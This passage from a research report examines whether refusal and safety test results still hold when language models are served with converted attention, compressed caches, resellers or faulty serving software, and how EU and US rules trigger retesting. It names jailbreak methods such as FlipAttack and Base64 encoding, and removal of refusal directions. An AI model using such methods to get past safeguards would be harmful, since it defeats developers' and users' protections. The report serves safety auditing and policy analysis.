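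MiniMax also tried to use further pre-training to convert a model with full attention to one that partly used sliding windows. It mixed the two kinds of attention between layers and within layers, but both versions became noticeably worse as the context grew longer. Sun's explanation is that the heads that find information far back in the text develop early in pre-training, and later training can hardly change them. A developer could leave these heads with full attention, but Sun considers it nearly impossible to find them all. A developer who wanted to spare every head that matters for refusals could have the same difficulty.

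DeepSeek's conversion went better than MiniMax's, perhaps partly because its indexer can select a distant token whenever it is relevant, while a sliding-window layer can't reach that token. DeepSeek also trained on nearly a trillion tokens after the change. MiniMax does not report how much training its conversion had, so we can't tell from these two cases which difference mattered more.

Sun's account gives no scores and lists other reasons for the decision, such as less mature software for linear attention, so it is weak evidence about the size of the loss. But MiniMax had a commercial reason to want attention that needs less compute to succeed, which makes its decision more credible. The decision was not permanent, as VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported in May 2026 that the next series would use sparse attention.

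### Losses that easier tests miss

*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) provides the figures missing from Sun's account, although for a different kind of attention. It compares DeepSeek-V3.2 with versions that have altered indexers, labelled with fractions from 1/2 to 1/32. The tests are LongBench, its harder successor LongBench v2, and RULER, which mostly tests whether a model can find items in long texts. The table gives the change in score, with an asterisk where the confidence interval excludes zero.

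| Altered indexer | LongBench | RULER | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 1/16 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −5.6* |
| 1/32 | −2.7* | −8.6* | −29.8* |
| 1/32, distilled | −1.1 | −6.4* | −5.2* |
| 1/32, distilled, with multi-layer indexer | −1.3 | −20.4* | −6.7* |

The last two versions look almost the same on LongBench, but one loses 6 points on RULER and the other 20. Of 14 altered versions, only one had a clear loss on LongBench, compared with seven on RULER. With 42 comparisons, one or two of the smaller losses could be due to chance, but not the largest ones.

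Distillation also repaired the damage unevenly. For the 1/32 version, it removed most of the loss on LongBench v2 but only about a quarter of the loss on RULER. So a developer who retrains a converted model until one set of scores recovers can't assume that its other abilities have recovered, let alone its refusals, which none of these tests measure.

The results may matter for agent safety, because following a rule during a long task can require multi-hop reasoning. Suppose an operator tells an agent never to send customer data outside the company. Much later, the agent finds a file called "export_7" and gets a request to email it to a supplier. To refuse, it has to connect the rule to the facts that the file contains customer data and the supplier is outside the company. A model that is worse at connecting them might break the rule even if it still refuses every request in AdvBench.

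### Testing which model an endpoint serves

An endpoint is an address to which customers send requests for a model. Customers can see only the answers, not the weights or the cache settings. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to compare an endpoint with the published weights by sampling several answers to each prompt from both and using a two-sample test to check whether the answers could come from the same distribution.

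Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Let $k(y, y')$ be this count, $P$ the distribution of the reference model's answers and $Q$ that of the endpoint's. The test statistic estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

If the distributions are the same, answers match as often between the two sources as within each one, and the result is zero. As a simple example, suppose each answer is one word and the test counts matching words instead of characters. The reference model answers "Sorry" 90% of the time and the endpoint 70%, and both otherwise answer "Sure". Two answers from the reference model match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, two from the endpoint with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. The result is $0.82 + 0.58 - 2 \times 0.66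 = 0.08$. To check whether such a value could arise by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

In trials with known alterations, such as quantized weights or a hidden watermark, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of cases, using an average of 10 answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the endpoints had a different distribution from answers generated with Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of Llama-3-8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model.

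The test can't identify what caused a difference. Only two of the companies disclosed changes that could affect the output. One of them, Together.ai, reported using quantization, yet its endpoints passed every test. A pass therefore does not show that a company runs the model unaltered. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.)

The prompts were Wikipedia extracts, programming tasks and chat questions, with no harmful requests. Amazon's endpoint for Llama-3-8B passed on Wikipedia and programming but failed on chat, so the result can depend on the type of prompt. An endpoint that passes on all three could therefore still behave differently when asked for something harmful.

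A safety tester could adapt the method by comparing refusal labels instead of characters. For each prompt, the statistic would then be $2(p - q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two versions refuse. Suppose one prompt's refusal rate falls from 90% to 70% and another's rises from 70% to 90%. The average stays at 80%, but the statistic is 0.08 for each prompt, so the changes do not cancel.

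One of the trials is also relevant to converted models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 programming examples, and the test then detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Retraining on one kind of text can therefore affect a model's answers to unrelated prompts.

### An audit with harmful requests

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) included safety tests in *Real Money, Fake Models*, their audit of shadow APIs, which are resellers that claim to offer models from companies such as OpenAI and Google but do not document how they get access. The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers. They used a method called fingerprinting, in which they asked each endpoint selected questions and looked for the known model with the most similar answers. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the best match was not the advertised model. The method was right 96%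 of the time in a trial with endpoints whose models the researchers knew.

They then used Gao's test to compare the three resellers' answers to harmful requests with the official endpoint's, for three models and two sets of requests. The answers differed detectably in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, and a mathematics test showed no difference from the official endpoint. But at every reseller, its answers to harmful requests from both collections differed from the official endpoint's. Matching fingerprints and similar mathematics answers were therefore not enough to conclude that the official endpoint's safety results would carry over to the resellers.

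The resold Gemini gave less harmful answers, but it was not necessarily safer. Under FlipAttack, one of the attacks, which disguises a request by reversing its characters, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 for the official endpoint and about 0.67 for the resellers, on a scale where higher is worse. The resold model was also less accurate on medical questions, at about 37% compared with 83.8% for the official endpoint, so it may just have been worse at reading the reversed text.

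GPT-5-mini became more harmful at one reseller when the attacker encoded requests in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. On AdvBench, its average score rose from 0.01 to 0.05. This fivefold increase is small in absolute terms, equivalent to two more fully harmful answers per run of 50 requests.

The resellers might have substituted another model, changed the original model's settings or added their own instructions, and the audit can't show which they did. It gives no information about the effect of a cheaper cache. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the three resellers they tested.

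### Checking tool calls in Kimi K2

Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, audits other companies' endpoints. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers who choose a provider by speed and price can overlook differences in accuracy. The verifier tests tool calls, the structured messages a model uses to run a search or another program.

Moonshot AI's K2 Vendor Verifier sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service, according to SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes two measures. The first is an F1 score for whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as the official version. It combines the share of the provider's calls that the official version also made with the share of the official version's calls that the provider reproduced. The second is whether each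 call has the required format. In results that Moonshot published for K2 Thinking in November 2025, its own service made 1,958 tool calls and the provider Fireworks made 1,703, all in the required format.

Such differences can arise without cheaper attention or a compressed cache. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran Kimi K2 with vLLM and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The main cause was the chat template. vLLM had left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the text instead of answering. vLLM also inserted stray code into some prompts and rejected calls with slightly unusual identifiers. Corrections, mostly to the template, raised the number of valid calls to 1,007.

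Another 318 calls were still invalid. In some of them, the model called tools that earlier messages mentioned but the current request did not include. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the model to the tools in the current request. vLLM had no such component at the time. A safety test of an agent on Moonshot's service would therefore have measured the model and the Enforcer together, and its results might not hold for the same weights on another server.

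Moonshot extended its checks when it released Kimi K2.6. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes differences between providers as widespread, though many of the earlier complaints came from wrong sampling settings. One of the six checks has the model write very long answers to mathematics problems, because short tests can miss cache errors and damage from quantization. None of the checks measures refusals. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, so adding a few thousand short harmful requests would lengthen the run only slightly.

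### Three faults in Anthropic's service

A developer's own service can also differ from the model the developer tested. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), by Anthropic, describes three faults that made some of its Claude models' answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | What happened | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for contexts of a million tokens | August 5 until fixes between September 4 and 18 |
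| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes gave high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | August 25 to September 2 |
| Token selection | A compiler error could remove the most probable token from consideration | Late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers then raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same servers as earlier ones, so some users had many bad answers and others none.

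The token-selection fault came from a faster, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. An older workaround for a rounding problem had hidden the error until Anthropic removed the workaround. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method.

Anthropic does not report any lost refusals, but dropping the most probable token could make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a model would begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 97% of the time, "Sure" 2% and "The" 1%. If the server drops "Sorry" and rescales the rest, the probability of "Sure" rises to 67%. The model might still refuse later in the answer, and Anthropic observes that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

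That ability to recover is one reason Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults. The company normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations and releases them first to a small group of users. But it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would reach only about four prompts in a test of 520, and none if the test ran on separate, correctly configured servers.

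Anthropic states that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load, and it attributes the problems entirely to the faults. But the second and third faults involved optimizations meant to make the service faster. The account gives no refusal rates for the affected requests, so it can't show whether the faults made Claude less safe. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users, which could also detect a routing fault.

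## When rules and developers' policies require a changed model to be tested again

The European Union's rules and California's law describe the changes that call for a repeated safety test in broad terms, such as a material change in a model's tendencies or a "substantially modified" version, and largely leave the developer to decide whether a particular change qualifies. Neither specifically lists a new attention design or a less precise cache. New York's law follows California's closely. The strictest duties in all three places apply only to very large models and mainly to the company that trained them, so another company that serves such a model with a compressed cache usually has no duty under these rules to test it again.

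### The original provider's duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models advanced enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider, usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market, must evaluate the model and keep its risks under control.

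The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The Commission mentions quantization and distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under the guidelines, everything a provider does to its model after the main pre-training run begins counts as development of the same model, even after release. A provider that converts its own model to shared heads, or serves it with a 4-bit cache, therefore does not create a new model, however much compute it uses. By this reasoning, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp would count as the same model as its predecessor, despite nearly a trillion tokens of further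 training with sparse attention.

The changed version is not exempt from testing. The provider has to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, and the Commission suggests combining ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. The Commission does not specify whether switching to a cache that costs less to run is a key decision.

### Full and lighter assessments in the Code of Practice

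In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how a provider can meet these duties. The Commission appointed them to lead the drafting. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. In a statement included in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the same text, the drafters give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers have these duties.

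The Code has two levels of assessment. At the lighter level, signatories run evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that they choose and justify. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute or a stage of development, and a signatory could also include changes to its serving software as a trigger point.

In the full assessment, a signatory identifies the risks, analyses them with thorough evaluations and decides whether they are acceptable. It does this before release, and again if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways), for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer. If the signatory made the change deliberately, it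 must finish the full assessment before releasing the changed version, though it can reuse earlier results that are still appropriate.

Converting heads and retraining the model resembles further post-training, so a signatory would have good reason to check for a material change. Cache quantization is not among the examples, but the list is open, and whether a change is material depends on its effect. Suppose a developer justified a release partly by the model's refusal to help with biological weapons. If a 4-bit cache eliminated as large a share of these refusals as Mistral-7B lost on general harmful requests, the justification would no longer hold. If the model kept refusing, the developer would not need to repeat the full assessment. But the developer can't know whether it will without a test, and the Code does not automatically require even the lighter evaluations when cache settings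 change.

Two other passages in the Code give a stronger reason to test the served variant. The glossary allows for many versions of the same model, and a risk assessment generally has to cover those in wide use, which clearly include the version that serves most users. The Code also requires external validity, meaning that test results must be a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It suggests showing this by documenting how test conditions differ from real ones. Testing a model with a 16-bit cache and serving it with a 4-bit cache would be one such difference.

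### The "similarly safe or safer" test

A signatory has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It does not have to arrange independent outside evaluations, publish a summary of its report on the model, or make the updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a signatory's most capable models. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and the signatory must know enough about how the reference model works.

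The comparison has three conditions. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the reference on short benchmarks of general and risk-related capabilities. Finally, there must be no known difference in capabilities, propensities or safety measures that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has increased.

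A model with converted heads would probably meet the benchmark condition easily, because conversion tends to lower scores slightly. The condition makes sense for dangerous capabilities, but a model that has stopped refusing some requests can also meet it.

Only the third condition could exclude such a model, and it applies only to *known* differences. A developer that has never compared the two versions' refusals knows of none. The drafters partly address this by requiring a safety margin wide enough to allow for missing information and measurement error. For compressed caches, the published cases of lost refusals are arguably reasonable grounds for doubt. For converted heads, no such cases have been published, apparently because nobody has run the test, so a developer could more easily argue that nothing suggests a problem. A paired test of refusals would be better evidence than either argument.

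### The one-third threshold for other companies

Different rules apply when another company modifies the model. The Commission considers such a company, called a downstream modifier, to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

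Suppose a company takes a model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, converts it to grouped-query attention and uptrains it with 5% of the original compute. The uptraining takes $1 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The threshold is about $6.7 \times 10^{24}$, so the company would have to uptrain the model for almost seven times as long to reach it. The other conversions described earlier are even further below the threshold, if their share of the original training steps or tokens is close to their share of the compute.

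| Change | Share of original training | Increase needed to reach one third |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged heads with uptraining (Ainslie and colleagues) | 5% | About 7 times |
| Conversion to latent attention (Ji and colleagues) | 0.3–0.6% | About 55 to 110 times |
| Conversion with distillation (Wang and colleagues) | Under 0.01% | Over 3,000 times |
| Cache quantization, eviction or merging | None | Never reaches it |

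If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the guidelines replace the threshold with a fixed one. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of $10^{25}$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Suppose a developer trained a model with $10^{26}$ operations and kept the number secret. A modifier that used $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations for uptraining would exceed the fixed threshold, even though this is only 5% of the original compute. Whether a change exceeds the threshold can therefore depend on what the modifier knows about the original compute.

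A company whose changes to a systemic-risk model exceed the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. The threshold applies only to downstream companies, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so the original provider can't use it to avoid reassessing its own changes.

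The threshold may be flexible, because the guidelines call it indicative and require a case-by-case assessment. A regulator could therefore argue that removing a model's refusals to help with weapons significantly changed its systemic risk, even if doing so took hardly any compute. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* supports a narrower reading, in which modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute.

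The original provider may still have to consider what others do to its model. The Commission holds those who modify a model extensively responsible because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such changes will affect the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of some smaller changes. Under the Code, signatories should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee them, the software around the model and the computing resources available when it runs. A developer that releases open weights can expect others to serve them with quantized caches, and it could test a few common settings before release.

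### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations. They must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the National Law Review, these duties are already in effect.

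The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but it required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer could base this decision on extra training compute, capability scores or a drop in refusals. Two companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same cache setting and both comply, if each followed its own framework. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

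When these large developers substantially modify a model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon. The law does not prescribe specific tests, so what the company has to measure again depends on the framework. Many requests in the usual refusal tests concern smaller harms, so a modified model could answer more of them without affecting this assessment.

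The wording also leaves some doubt about whose modifications count. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, said the rule clearly covered changes by the original developer but was unclear about changes by anyone else. The enacted law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than a threshold amount of computing power to train a model. A company that adds a short conversion run to someone else's model therefore seems to be outside the definition, although the law counts fine-tuning towards a model's total compute.

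New York's RAISE Act has the same compute threshold and also requires a report for substantially modified models. The governor signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Like California, New York requires large developers to explain in their frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to need a report (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new state office might clarify what counts as substantial, since it will have the power to issue detailed rules (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*).

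New York's rules are clearer about hosting companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies which only use, host, license or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. An operator that turns on cache eviction for a downloaded model would therefore not have to file a report. If a modified model is involved in a serious incident, the original developer may not know what the other company changed. The governor's memo on the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lets the developer describe the limits of its knowledge in its incident report.

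### What developers have to disclose about the tested version

In California, a developer can include the required information in a system card, which many companies publish with a new model. The law requires the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, and large developers must also include risk summaries. It does not require developers to disclose the attention design, the precision of the weights or cache, or the serving software used in the tests. A system card can therefore comply with the law without showing whether the company tested the version that it provides to users.

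Signatories to the EU's Code have to disclose more, but mainly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Their reports must describe the versions on offer, any differences in risk between them, how the evaluations were run, and how scores compare across versions and test settings. They must also give the AI Office relevant information about material changes in systemic risk. The Code's examples of such information include a summary of new architectures that make models much more efficient. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

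A system card would support a claim about a served variant only if it identified the exact weights, the precision of the weights and cache, any eviction or merging, and the serving program and chat template. The last two matter because they can change the output of an unaltered model, as they did with Kimi K2's tool calls.

### Compute or behaviour as the trigger

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a company can apply it before changing a model. The Commission wanted a criterion that is simple to check because many companies have to work out whether they are providers. Training compute is a single number that companies can usually estimate without running tests or disputing a judge's labels. Setting the threshold relative to the original model's training compute also treats large and small models alike, since larger models need more compute to process the same amount of additional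 data.

The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities, and it is a worse proxy for whether a model refuses harmful requests. A company could remove an open model's refusal direction without further training, as Arditi and colleagues did, and so stay far below the one-third compute threshold. Capability scores would not be a reliable trigger for retesting either, because they barely changed in those experiments.

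A trigger based on measured behaviour would catch such a change, but a full assessment after every adjustment would be impractical. The Code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and an operator may change its serving software more often than that. A paired refusal test with a few thousand prompts takes much less work.

A signatory could use this test as one of the Code's lighter evaluations, run it whenever the cache settings or attention design changed, and begin a full assessment if the loss exceeded a margin set in advance. But it would choose its own margin, prompts and judge, and a lenient choice of any of them could hide a real loss. A regulator could prevent this by specifying all three, but would have to keep some of the prompts secret so that developers could not train their models to refuse those particular requests.
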